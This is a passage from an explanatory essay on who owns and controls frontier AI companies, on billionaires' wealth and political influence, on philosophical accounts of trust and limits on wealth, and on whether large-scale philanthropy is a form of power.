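# Billionaires, AI companies and distrust: weighing philanthropy against concentrated power

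## Who holds wealth and power in AI, and what distrust means

A handful of companies develop artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available. They are usually called frontier AI companies, and five of them matter most to the dispute over wealth and power in AI. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Meta runs Facebook and develops its own models. SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company, took over Elon Musk's AI firm xAI in February 2026.

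The people behind these companies hold some of the largest fortunes in history. Several spend heavily on elections, and several have promised to give away most of their money. Critics see a concentration of power, in which a few people can make decisions that bind or strongly affect many, and others can do little to stop them. Defenders describe them as builders and donors whose products and gifts reach people who never paid for them.

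The Swiss bank UBS counted more than 3,300 billionaires in 2026, with a combined wealth of $19.7 trillion, according to CNN الاقتصادية's *عدد المليارديرات في العالم 2026.. كم تبلغ ثرواتهم؟* (2026). The richest of them are heavily involved in AI. Forbes magazine's list for 1 December, reported in InternetUA's *Ілон Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026), puts the combined wealth of the ten richest people at $2.8 trillion. Elon Musk, the Google co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg hold more than half of that. Jeff Bezos, second on the list, founded Amazon, which is a large shareholder in Anthropic. These people made most of their money from search advertising, social networks, online shopping, rockets and cars, and they now own much of AI as well.

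### Who owns the companies and who controls them

At Anthropic, voting power differs widely from ownership. When its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reported that none of that stock carries a vote. The seven co-founders together own about an eighth of the company but have 50.1% of the votes. They get this majority through a single share of a special class, held by an entity called Founder LLC whose only members are the seven. As Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*, the public can buy ordinary shares with one vote each, but no one can outvote the founders.

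Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, gave Anthropic's "fully diluted" value as about $1.5 trillion at the offering price of $83 a share. That figure includes shares that do not exist yet but that employees and lenders may later claim. A day after trading began, with shares at about $85, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, put the company at around $1.1 trillion. The share price had hardly changed, so nearly all of the gap comes from how many shares are counted.

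OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, added a business in 2019 and reorganised that business in October 2025. Microsoft received a 27% stake, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26%, and employees and other investors held 47%, according to American Bazaar. These percentages are probably out of date, because new shares shrink the portion of any holder who does not buy more. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and reportedly another $11 billion in November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* states that the Foundation controls the business, and this control does not depend on having the biggest stake.

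Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's business. Directors of these for-profit companies must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, and the law lets them put that purpose ahead of profit in a given decision. The public gets much less from this arrangement than the name suggests, because under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies register, only shareholders can directly sue directors for failing to balance profit and purpose.

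The other three companies have simpler arrangements. Alphabet owns all of Google DeepMind, and Page and Brin hold a majority of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes the same way. Musk founded SpaceX and runs it. Investors cannot buy shares in Google DeepMind or Meta's AI division separately, so neither has its own market price.

| Company | Latest value | Main owners | Who controls it | Leading fortunes |
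|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $1.5 trillion fully diluted at listing; about $1.1 trillion in existing shares on 20 November 2026 | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, the founders about an eighth | Seven co-founders | About $20 billion for each founder (Quiroz-Gutierrez) |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion, November 2026 (Deutscher) | Microsoft about 27%, OpenAI Foundation 26% (October 2025) | OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's own holding: about $167 billion at the end of 2025 |
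| Google DeepMind | No separate price | Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Page $244 billion, Brin $225 billion (InternetUA) |
| Meta | No separate price for its AI division | Public shareholders and Mark Zuckerberg | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg $218 billion (InternetUA) |
| SpaceX, including xAI | $1.68 trillion, 5 November 2026 | Elon Musk and public shareholders | Elon Musk | Musk $890 billion (InternetUA) |

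The SpaceX price comes from Osmonbekov (2026), *'The nail that sticks out gets hammered first'*, and covers rockets and satellites as well as AI. The Foundation's holdings, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), belong to a nonprofit and are not anyone's personal wealth.

Fortunes of this kind move with the stock market. Musk became the first person worth a trillion dollars when SpaceX listed in June 2026. The Business Times' *SpaceX IPO makes Elon Musk the world’s first trillionaire* (2026) valued his SpaceX stake at roughly $866 billion, and South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk becomes world’s first trillionaire after SpaceX IPO* (2026) put his total fortune at almost $1.05 trillion. By October he had dropped below a trillion for the second time, Burleigh (2026) reported in *Elon Musk just lost his trillionaire status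 again after three days*. By 25 November he had lost more than Brin's entire fortune since June, and the Bloomberg index put his wealth at $813 billion, according to International Business Times' *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026).

Musk says of such numbers that the money is not "sitting in a bank account", which is fair, because nobody could sell $800 billion of shares at today's price. But an owner can benefit from shares without selling them, since shares can carry votes and banks lend against them.

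### Money, politics, technology and information

Arguments about billionaires and AI often slide between four kinds of power. Evidence for one of them does not establish the others.

Wealth gives people the power to buy, hire, fund and give. Steve Ballmer, a former chief executive of Microsoft, is a fairly clear example of wealth without other kinds of power, since he has $153 billion by Forbes's count but no AI company to run. When donors give money away, the route they choose affects how long they keep influence over it. Many gifts of shares in technology companies go into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction and has no deadline for paying the money out. A sponsoring charity becomes the legal owner of the shares, and the donor can recommend grants at any time. A private foundation, by comparison, must pay out roughly 5% of its assets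 each year. Anthropic works with a provider of donor-advised funds for its employees' giving, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Its founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares, though the pledge is not legally binding.

Political influence is the power to affect who governs and what laws they pass. In the United States, large sums commonly go through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give to candidates or coordinate with them. Donors can also pay for lobbying or advocacy groups. By Osmonbekov's account, Musk spent an estimated $427.5 million to $483 million backing Republicans in 2026, but Democrats swept the midterm elections, so spending and influence need to be measured separately.

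Control of a technology is the power to decide what it does, who may use it and when to shut someone out. That power doesn't have to come from owning shares. Amazon and Google have no vote at Anthropic, but Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over the coming years, whether or not it uses what it pays for. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A company in that position has to listen to its suppliers. The clearest worry about a cut-off concerns SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink. After reports that Ukraine's military had lost access to it without notice, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Musk to ask about the company's ability to restrict access.

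Control of information means influencing what the public reads and hears, and also knowing things that outsiders cannot find out. Musk owns the social network X, Bezos owns *The Washington Post*, and Meta owns Instagram and WhatsApp. AI companies have a newer form of influence because they train the chatbots that people now ask for facts and advice. An AI company also knows what its unreleased models can do, while regulators and customers mostly learn what it chooses to tell them. The companies also have this advantage over one another. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud partners, who sell rival models, can see its prices and commercial terms.

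Musk has all four. The directors of the OpenAI Foundation have a lot of control over a technology but no personal claim on the Foundation's billions. The distinction between wealth and control matters most when someone offers a gift in response to a complaint about power. Anthropic's founders get their majority from one special share, not from the size of their holdings, so they could give away their fortunes without giving up control. That would address an objection to their wealth but not to their voting power.

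### Trust, distrust and trustworthiness

In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the American political theorist Russell Hardin describes trust as a three-part relation in which one person trusts another about a particular matter. I trust you about that matter if I believe that your interest includes mine, typically because you want our relationship to continue and would lose something by letting me down. Hardin called this "encapsulated interest". On this account trust is a belief, so people can't simply decide to trust someone, or owe them trust as a courtesy.

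In the context of AI companies, distrust means a settled expectation that someone may not act in your interest unless checked. It is stronger than the lack of opinion most people have about most company directors. It also differs from hostility, because you can expect people to follow their own interest without wishing them harm.

Hardin's account gives people less reason to trust the founder of a very large company than a local shopkeeper. A shopkeeper who cheats a regular customer loses that customer, whereas the founder of a trillion-dollar company has no relationship with any given member of the public and loses nothing if that person walks away. Millions of customers leaving together would hurt the company, but people who never bought anything, such as someone whose job a model replaces, cannot leave. Some philosophers object that Hardin leaves too little room for people who honor strangers'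 trust out of conscience. This is a good objection, and it is relevant to AI because founders often ask people to trust them because of their values. Still, a stranger can usually check a person's incentives more easily than their conscience.

In the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later talks, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that "more trust" is a foolish goal, because people can also trust swindlers. The sensible aim is well-placed trust, which means trusting only those who are trustworthy. Judging that takes evidence about a specific task. O'Neill would trust a certain teacher to teach small children to read, but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, a person might rely on an AI company to write good software and still want someone else to write the laws about it.

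Trustworthiness means having the motives, competence and outside constraints that make trust well placed. The definition includes constraints because outsiders can seldom see motives. The most important constraint is accountability, which is a duty to answer to others who can find out what you did and can penalise, overrule or remove you.

If a sports club's treasurer can draw on its bank account alone, the members might vote to require a second signature without accusing the treasurer of theft. They may like the treasurer, but they cannot watch every payment, an honest treasurer can make mistakes or come under pressure, and one day someone else will hold the job. They distrust an office in which one person can empty the account. In the eighteenth century, David Hume wrote that constitution-makers should suppose every man a knave, though he found it strange that a maxim could be "true in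 politics" and "false in fact".

One can think well of Anthropic's founders, Zuckerberg or Musk and still object to any of them holding a position from which no other shareholder can remove them. This leaves open how much checking is worthwhile. Requiring a second signature on payments, for example, slows all of them, even urgent ones, and a bad co-signatory can block good ones.

### What polls show about trust

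The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It found that 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. About six in ten experts at universities felt this way, compared with about four in ten at private companies. Experts at companies may be more confident because they know more or because they have a stake in the answer, and the survey doesn't show which.

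The government is the obvious check on these companies, but in the same survey 62% of the public also had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively.

In May 2025, Gallup and Bentley University asked about 3,000 American adults how much they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Only 31% answered "some" or "a lot", but that was up from 21% two years before. The question was about businesses in general, most of which use AI but do not build it, so the rise may be weak evidence about trust in the frontier companies.

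In a 36-country survey Pew published in January 2025, 60% of people in the median country said that rich people having too much political influence contributes a great deal to economic inequality. In a Pew survey of about 5,000 American adults published a month later, 54% had an unfavourable view of Musk and 67% of Zuckerberg. Opinion of Musk split sharply by party, which suggests that many people were judging his politics. Disliking someone is also different from expecting them to act against your interest.

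All of these surveys predate the SpaceX and Anthropic listings. They show roughly how common distrust is, but they cannot show whether it is justified. That depends on what the companies and their owners do and on who can stop them, which few respondents are in a position to know. O'Neill also cautioned that people keep relying every day on institutions they tell pollsters they distrust.

There are four main positions in the dispute. Some argue that very large fortunes threaten democracy, and that giving on the same scale is also a form of power. Others defend founders and donors for what they build and give away. A third group fears that advanced AI will make concentrated control far more dangerous than before, while a fourth would rather leave the technology with a few careful companies than spread it widely. Much of their disagreement is about whether money buys political results, how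 much of the promised giving is binding, whether anyone can overrule an AI company's leaders, and what measurement and law can do about concentration.

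## Why large fortunes are said to threaten democracy

The democratic case against large fortunes does not depend on how their owners made the money or on what kind of people they are. At its strongest, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The owner of a large fortune can turn it into political influence.
2. Citizens of a democracy have a claim to a roughly equal chance of influencing its decisions, whether they are rich or poor.
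3. Voters can remove an office-holder, but they cannot remove the owner of a fortune.
4. Therefore, large fortunes give their owners political power that other citizens never granted and cannot take back, and those citizens have good reason to distrust it unless something else keeps it in check.

A person could accept this conclusion and still think that nobody should have to give up any money. The case for limiting wealth also depends on the premise that no milder measure would stop money from turning into influence. Many critics of billionaires argue for both distrust and a limit on wealth, but several of the best objections apply only to the limit.

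### Rawls on the fair value of political liberties

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of the claim that citizens should have roughly equal political influence. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and in later lectures, he distinguished a liberty from its worth. A rich person and a poor person may have the same legal right to travel, but the right is worth more to the one who can afford the fare. Rawls accepted most differences of this kind, as long as the inequalities behind them left the poorest better off than they would otherwise be. He made an exception for the political liberties, such as voting and standing for office. He argued that these must have their "fair value", meaning that everyone has a fair opportunity to hold office and to influence political decisions, whatever their economic position.

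Rawls made the exception because he thought politics has limited space. A legislature passes only one law on a given question and its members have only so many hours to listen, so people with more money can combine and crowd out the rest. By contrast, my car works just as well after my neighbour buys a better one. Rawls doubted that even the inequalities his own theory allows would be small enough to prevent this crowding out. He did not want to extend the guarantee to every liberty. Equalising the worth of religious freedom, for example, would mean paying for some people's pilgrimages and cathedrals, which he thought would divide society.

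Rawls's remedy was to keep political parties independent of large concentrations of private power, with the public paying much of the cost of politics. He later went further and rejected welfare-state capitalism, mainly because it does not try to secure the fair value of political liberty. That system taxes and redistributes income but leaves most property in few hands. *What is the Argument for the Fair Value of Political Liberty?* (2020) points out that Rawls never clearly stated how his theory leads to the guarantee of fair value, but his point about limited space is persuasive even to someone who rejects the rest of the theory.

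### Pettit and the kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit starts from the Roman idea that a slave with a kind master is still a slave. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines interference as removing, replacing or misrepresenting one of a person's options, or credibly threatening to do so. Someone dominates you in a choice if they have the power to interfere in it more or less at will, even if they never do. He gives the example of a worker who can speak about politics only because an employer who could fire them for it chooses not to.

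Pettit's standard for protection from other people is the "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This does not require complete protection, so social norms can sometimes be enough to restrain the rich, and trivial penalties may not matter. The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, those important for living well in a given society, such as communicating, moving house and making contracts.

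Under Pettit's definition of domination, a billionaire who owned only government bonds might not dominate anyone. Starlink fits the definition much better, because an army that cannot do without the satellites depends on the goodwill of whoever can switch them off. Campaign money is a harder case, because a donor who wins over a senator has not removed any of other citizens' options.

Pettit's critic Niko Kolodny thinks the deeper wrong is subordination, or being set beneath another person. As Pettit describes the view, people can be subordinate because they have less power than others over how third parties behave, which seems to fit lobbying. But Kolodny also thinks subordination arises only between individuals in a genuine relationship, and few voters have one with Elon Musk. *A Neo-Republican Argument for Limitarianism* offers a way to treat political money as a source of domination,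 which is Pettit's concern. It argues that freedom from domination depends on citizens having an equal opportunity for political influence. The state can interfere with everyone, so anyone with outsized influence over the state has some of that power.

### Robeyns and an upper limit on wealth

Ingrid Robeyns, a philosopher at Utrecht University, named limitarianism, the view that it is wrong to have more resources than a person needs to flourish fully. In *Having Too Much*, a chapter first published in 2017, Robeyns (2023) defends this view for the world as it is and leaves open whether such wealth would be objectionable in an ideal one. She argues that surplus money would do more good if it met urgent needs, and she also makes the democratic argument, that large fortunes threaten democracy.

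Robeyns takes from the political philosopher Thomas Christiano four ways in which money becomes political power:

- Donors fund politicians, who then feel indebted to them or keep quiet to avoid upsetting them.
- Candidates who cannot raise money never reach the ballot, so donors help to decide what an election is about.
- Rich people buy media outlets, hire lobbyists and pay for think tanks, which affects what the public and officials come to believe.
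- Owners of large firms can threaten to move production abroad if a government passes a law they dislike.

The last of these requires no donation. Robeyns adds that the very rich lose almost nothing by spending on politics. A poor family that gives a hundred dollars to a campaign may have to go without groceries, while a billionaire can give from surplus wealth, which she defines as money that adds nothing to its owner's flourishing.

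The democratic argument against large fortunes depends only on the rich having a lasting advantage in their chance of influencing politics. A rich person can lose an election campaign and still have had a far better chance of affecting it than people without such wealth. How often donors get what they pay for is a separate, empirical question.

### Designing institutions for knaves

Hume's maxim that constitution-makers should suppose every man a knave comes from his 1741 essay on the independence of Parliament. He thought people were generally more honest in private life than in politics, because a concern for honour restrains individuals but works badly in groups, where "a man is sure to be approved of by his own party" when he serves its interest. He added that an assembly decides by majority, so if self-interest moves most of its members, the whole body acts as if none of them were honest.

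James Madison built on a similar idea in *Federalist* No. 51, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, and angels in government would need no controls. He considered elections the main control, but thought experience had shown the need for further precautions. He proposed giving each branch the means and the motive to resist the others, so that rival interests would make up for the lack of better motives.

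This reasoning supports distrust of a role, as with the sports club's treasurer, even without evidence of bad character. People have to write the rules for a powerful position before they know who will hold it, and the rules usually outlast the first holder. Pettit likewise defines "arbitrary" power as unchecked power, whether or not its holder would use it badly. Hume's remark about parties is also relevant to companies with a strong sense of mission, where colleagues may approve of almost anything that seems to serve the cause.

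The economist Bruno Frey argued in 1997 that following the maxim that rules should be written for knaves can drive out civic virtue, because people treated as suspects stop acting from conscience. The maxim also applies to everyone who holds power, including the officials who would tax or regulate the rich. It therefore supports checks on private power, but gives little support for moving that power to a government with few checks of its own.

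### How writers apply the argument to technology leaders

In *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy*, Sitaraman (2026) argues that concentrated wealth and power threaten constitutional democracy from within and corrupt its dealings with other countries, and that foreign-policy experts have largely missed the danger. He opens with the June 2026 G7 summit of wealthy democracies in the French Alps. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sat on either side of President Trump, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce sat beside President Macron.

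The charge of oligarchy comes from several political directions. Writing in Poland's left-wing press, Troost (2026) argues in *Wybór jest prosty* that there will be no democracy as long as billionaires exist. Joel Kotkin, who is often critical of the left, compares technology owners to the barons who confronted King John in 1215. His spiked essay, *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026), describes Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon as each worth more than Italy or Canada. The comparison with countries is weak because it appears to set companies' market value against countries' annual output, and because companies, unlike states, cannot tax or arrest people. In *Democracy in an Age of Powermaxxing*, the economist Paul Krugman complains of billionaires who do favours for the Trump administration while spending heavily on elections. He was responding to people who treat such worries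 as a "derangement syndrome".

The G7 seating is good evidence of access, though it does not show what the executives obtained. It supports the argument about fortunes less well. Hassabis runs a laboratory that Alphabet owns, and Altman was there because he runs OpenAI. The hosts would probably have invited them even if a tax had just taken most of their personal wealth. They were invited because they control a technology that governments want, and the democratic argument has to cover that kind of power separately.

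Kotkin also mentions a check on technology executives that critics tend to overlook. He cites a former head of a San Francisco business association who thinks these executives go along with their staff's politics because they "fear their employees". That fear may restrain a chief executive who needs scarce engineers, but it does little for citizens who disagree with the engineers.

### The reply that many people have unequal influence

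John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, called the idea that citizens can have anything like equal influence "a fantasy" in an interview with Northwestern Pritzker Law about his 2026 book in defence of the rich. In an earlier City Journal essay, *Why Democracy Needs the Rich*, he argues that journalists, academics and civil servants have more sway over politics than wealthy donors do and hold much more uniform views. Federal employees gave 95% of their presidential contributions to Hillary Clinton in 2016, for example, whereas the richest 4% of Americans leaned Republican in 2008 and slightly Democratic in 2012. He also argues that unions and professional guilds win benefits for their members at everyone else's expense, and that only the rich have the means to push back against such groups and against the state.

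McGinnis is right that nobody can equalise influence itself. A gifted columnist will always sway more readers than a dull one, and preventing that would mean silencing people. But this refutes only the premise that everyone should have equal influence, and Rawls defended the weaker premise that a person's chance of influence should not depend on wealth. The comparison with other groups also leaves out differences in how they hold their influence. Union and party leaders answer to members who can vote them out. Celebrities face no such vote, but their endorsements work only on people who admire them, while a donor with enough money can advertise a cause that has no admirers. Newspapers are a poor example of a rival power because a billionaire can buy one, as Jeff Bezos did.

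Madison hoped that many competing interests would protect a republic, which lends some support to the idea of the rich as a counterweight. The idea works best where rich people disagree with one another. McGinnis grants that politicians often follow the views of the wealthy on taxation, spending and regulation, and on questions like the minimum wage those views differ from the public's. A balance between Republican and Democratic billionaires is not much help on such questions. The counterweight also fails when owners seek the government's favour instead of resisting it, as Krugman complains they do.

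A related reply, made in the Kirk Center's review of the book, *Why Democracy Needs the Rich*, is that wealth would lose much of its political importance if the state could grant fewer subsidies and privileges. This is plausible for subsidies but less convincing for companies that mainly want to avoid regulation, since a weaker state would give them what they want without any lobbying.

### The reply that markets hold business leaders to account

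The American philosophers Jessica Flanigan and Christopher Freiman challenge the idea that owners of fortunes answer to nobody. In *Wealth Without Limits* (2022), they argue that company heads generally have to answer to the public more than government officials do. They also think billionaires are usually better placed than officials to help the poor. Mohamed's *Don't hate billionaires like Jeff Bezos* reports their view that people hold billionaires to a higher standard than politicians, although politicians can also amass far more power than most citizens. In the philosophers' view, customers pay a company because they want what it sells, whereas officials get most people to pay by threatening them. They add that poverty is what makes the gap between rich and poor objectionable.

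Voters never choose most government officials, and a dissatisfied customer can often leave a company sooner than a dissatisfied voter can change a government, so the lack of a vote does not by itself make a business leader unaccountable. But customers judge products, and someone who stops paying for a chatbot because its maker funds a super PAC has to give up a useful tool to register a small protest. Someone who never used the chatbot cannot protest this way at all. Investors cannot dismiss a founder who holds most of the shareholder votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

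The point about poverty does not answer the democratic argument. Flanigan and Freiman say that entrepreneurs get rich by "baking more pie", and an economy can grow so that everyone has more. But political influence cannot grow this way, because a larger say for one citizen means a smaller say for others. Their defence is therefore much stronger against those who think great wealth is unjust in itself than against those who worry about what it can buy in politics.

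### Campaign rules instead of a limit on wealth

A more moderate critic might accept the whole case for distrust but see no need to limit fortunes, since laws could instead restrict donations, fund campaigns publicly and support independent broadcasting. The philosopher Dean Machin has suggested giving the super-rich a choice between a 100% tax on wealth above a certain level and the loss of some political rights.

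Robeyns favours many such rules but thinks they cannot restore political equality. Rich people could still fund think tanks even if they gave up the right to vote, and they would still meet officials at the same schools and clubs. According to *Limiting lifetime inheritances and gifts*, individuals differ vastly in their ability to turn money into influence even in the European Union, where many countries restrict business donations.

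In the United States, campaign laws face a legal barrier. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that the government may not restrict some people's political speech to give others a relatively louder voice. Rawls criticised that decision because it rejects the idea of fair value. Liberal Currents' *Billionaires Are Hoarding Power, Not Money* concludes that Americans must tax the fortunes instead. But if the rich have enough influence to defeat campaign laws, they may well be able to defeat a tax too.

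Unequal political influence does not by itself justify a cap on wealth, because campaign rules can block some of the routes to influence that Robeyns lists, especially donations, without taking anyone's property. But these rules do not prevent an owner from threatening to move a business abroad, or from buying a newspaper or social network.

### Whether a limit on wealth would work

Volacu and Dumitru (2018), in *Assessing Non-intrinsic Limitarianism*, question whether Robeyns's proposed cap would achieve its purpose. Timmer (2018), in *Defending the Democratic Argument for Limitarianism*, sets out their two objections and replies to them.

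In their efficacy objection, they imagine a society in which everyone has €100,000 and nobody can have more. One person spends the money on a holiday. Another joins like-minded friends in spending it on politics, and they gain far more influence. A cap therefore cannot guarantee political equality. Timmer accepts this but calls a cap a partial measure that would make the cost of political spending more equal and could work alongside other rules.

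Timmer has the stronger argument in this exchange, though a lot depends on the level of the cap. Musk spent at least an estimated $427.5 million on the 2026 elections. If wealth were capped at €100,000, several thousand people would have to spend everything they had to match that, and the need to agree with one another would itself be a check. In her 2024 book *Limitarianism*, Robeyns suggested a political limit of around 10 million per person, in euros or dollars. Under that limit, about forty people could match Musk's spending.

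One objection to a 100% tax above the line is that it would discourage productive work and leave generous rich people with nothing to give. Timmer replies that other policies would do less harm. He discusses a scheme by the Italian thinker Eugenio Rignano that taxes inherited wealth more heavily each time it passes to another generation, so people can still earn money and leave it to their children. This answers the worry about incentives fairly well, but it would hardly affect the leading AI fortunes. Musk, Zuckerberg and the founders of Anthropic and Google made most of their money themselves, and the scheme taxes self-made wealth most lightly.

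Other critics doubt that the argument is about wealth itself. Huseby, in *The Limits of Limitarianism*, finds Robeyns's theory plausible in many ways but "not limitarian as such". *The Expressive Injustice of Being Rich* summarises a similar charge, that other principles could supply any reason democratic equality gives for objecting to wealth above a fixed line. This criticism succeeds against the line Robeyns drew in her original chapter. A surgeon may have more money than anyone needs to flourish and still have no noticeable effect on politics, so a democratic limit has to depend on what money can buy in politics, which varies from country to country.

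Even a well-chosen limit on personal wealth would miss some of the power that worries critics of AI companies. Anthropic's founders and the directors of the OpenAI Foundation would keep their control, because it doesn't depend on how rich they are.

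## Why large-scale giving is said to be a form of power

Critics of philanthropy argue that a fortune can still bring political influence when its owner gives it away. They say that donors usually decide where their money goes, and that a decision about a billion dollars can affect what schools teach, which diseases scientists study and which policies officials hear about. Giving can even increase a donor's influence, since few people refuse to meet someone who might fund them.

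### From Rockefeller's charter to Rob Reich

In 1910 the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller asked Congress to charter a foundation that could spend his money on almost anything that would benefit mankind. He offered concessions to calm fears about the foundation's power. One would have let a board appointed by Congress veto its trustees, according to RealClearPolicy's *Is Philanthropy Anti-Democratic?* (2018). Congress still turned him down, and he got a charter from New York State in 1913.

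Some opponents objected to where the money came from. Theodore Roosevelt said that no amount of charity could make up for misconduct in acquiring such a fortune. Others objected to the foundation itself, which one critic of the time called "repugnant to the whole idea of democratic society". This second objection applies even to a donor who earned the money fairly.

The Stanford political scientist Rob Reich (2018), in *Just Giving*, gave that complaint its best-known modern form. He describes big philanthropy as a way of turning private assets into public influence, and objects to three features. Foundations are largely unaccountable because they answer to neither voters nor customers. They can last forever, so a donor's wishes may direct money long after the donor's death. They also receive generous tax advantages, so other taxpayers help pay for the donor's choices. One of his examples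 is Bill Gates, whose foundation has had so much influence on American schools that the historian Diane Ravitch called him the country's unelected school superintendent.

Defenders of foundations answer that foundations cannot pass laws. They pay for research and pilot projects, and elected officials decide whether to adopt the results. This is a fair reply when a foundation publishes a study that officials are free to ignore. It is weaker when a school district is short of money and the grant comes with conditions, because officials may then adopt a policy they would not have chosen or paid for themselves.

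### What a tax-deductible gift costs the public

An American in the top tax bracket who sells shares worth $100 that cost almost nothing, as a founder's shares usually do, keeps $76.20 after capital gains tax of 23.8%. Giving the shares to charity instead avoids that tax, and the donor can also deduct the shares' full market value from other income. Since the start of 2026, each dollar deducted has saved a top-bracket donor 35 cents, down from 37 cents. *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains the change.

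- The treasury forgoes $23.80 in capital gains tax and $35 in income tax, or $58.80 in all.
- The donor gives up the $76.20 from a sale but saves $35 in income tax, so the gift costs $41.20.

A $100 gift of cash would cost the same donor $65. Critics sometimes use higher figures for the public's share. An opinion piece from Common Dreams (2022), for example, puts it at "up to 74 cents" on the dollar by also counting estate tax. At 2026 rates, including the 40% estate tax brings the lost tax revenue to about $75 if the donor would otherwise have left the money to heirs.

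These figures overstate the subsidy for the very largest gifts. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026) notes that deductions for gifts of shares to a public charity cannot exceed 30% of a donor's income for the year, or 20% if the shares go to most private foundations. Donors can carry the excess forward for only five years. For example, a founder with a steady income of $100 million a year who gives $1 billion of shares to a public charity can deduct at most $180 million of the gift, and the treasury forgoes about $30 per $100 given. If the founder would never have sold the shares, the gift avoids no capital gains tax, and the figure falls to about $6 before counting any estate tax.

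*Plutocrats or Pluralists?*, a critical review of Reich's book from the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, disputes that the deduction is a subsidy. A defender can say that the deduction just leaves the income people give away untaxed, whatever rate they would have paid. That argument works for cash but not for appreciated shares, because the donor never pays tax on the gain and still deducts it from other income.

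Reich thinks the deduction gives rich people more say in which causes flourish. He would replace it with a tax credit, for example 25% of any gift up to a limit of $1,000 a year, so that a billionaire and a bus driver would get the same help with a $100 gift. Congress has since taken a small step in this direction. Since 2026, taxpayers who do not itemise their deductions, the great majority, have been able to deduct up to $1,000 of gifts, though the saving still depends on their tax rate.

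Reich's plan would be a real loss to charities, but the evidence does not support the Roundtable's prediction that it would devastate charitable giving. The Congressional Research Service reviewed studies of how donors respond to tax and estimated that a 10% rise in the cost of giving reduces gifts by about 5%. The average tax saving on donations is about 15%, so abolishing the deduction altogether might reduce individual giving by a little under a tenth. The cost would rise much more for rich donors of shares, so their gifts could fall further.

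### Reich's defence of foundations

Reich argues in *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?*, and again in the book, that foundations' lack of accountability can be useful, and he does not want to abolish them. Politicians need results before the next election and companies need them before investors lose patience, whereas a foundation can fund an experiment that takes twenty years and may well fail. He calls this role "discovery". One of his examples is Andrew Carnegie's funding of public libraries. Carnegie usually paid for the building and required the town to provide the land and the running costs, so local taxpayers had to decide that they wanted a library.

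Another defence is that having many donors spreads power out. A government tends to fund what most voters want, while donors can fund minority arts, unpopular research or groups that sue the government. Reich accepts part of this but thinks rich people's preferences are too unrepresentative to justify their foundations this way. *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, a reply in Boston Review, goes further and argues that pluralism and discovery may only partly offset the harm plutocratic institutions do to democracy. Ordinary donors could also pool small gifts to fund some of the same experiments.

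The Roundtable finds Reich inconsistent because he wants foundations to experiment but objects to Gates's work on schools. It also dislikes his suggestion that small foundations should close because they cannot fund discovery, since many of them support local groups in places with few rich people. That second objection seems right to me only if local giving needs a foundation, and a family could give directly. The objection about Gates is harder to answer, and Inside Philanthropy's *"Impossible to Justify." A Political Scientist Takes on American Philanthropy* (2019) raises a similar one. Donors who support voter ID laws or the privatisation of pensions can also call their grants discovery, and Reich offers no clear way to tell them they are wrong.

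Three historians pressed Reich on such questions in a forum on HistPhil, a blog about the history of philanthropy. Benjamin Soskis argued that people can judge a foundation only by looking closely at particular gifts in their political setting. Stanley Katz objected that equality is not a formal value in the US Constitution, and doubted that philanthropy is the best way to get the benefits Reich hopes for. In *Rob Reich Responds*, Reich answered Katz that he was writing about democracies in general, not interpreting the Constitution. He conceded Soskis's point and agreed that his book does not say how to judge Jeff Bezos, the Koch brothers or any other living donor.

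Asking who makes the final decision would fill some of this gap. A foundation that pays for a trial of a new teaching method, publishes the results and leaves the decision to school boards is helping voters choose. If it keeps paying for the method across a whole state because it likes the results, it has made the choice for them.

### Donors who decide for other people

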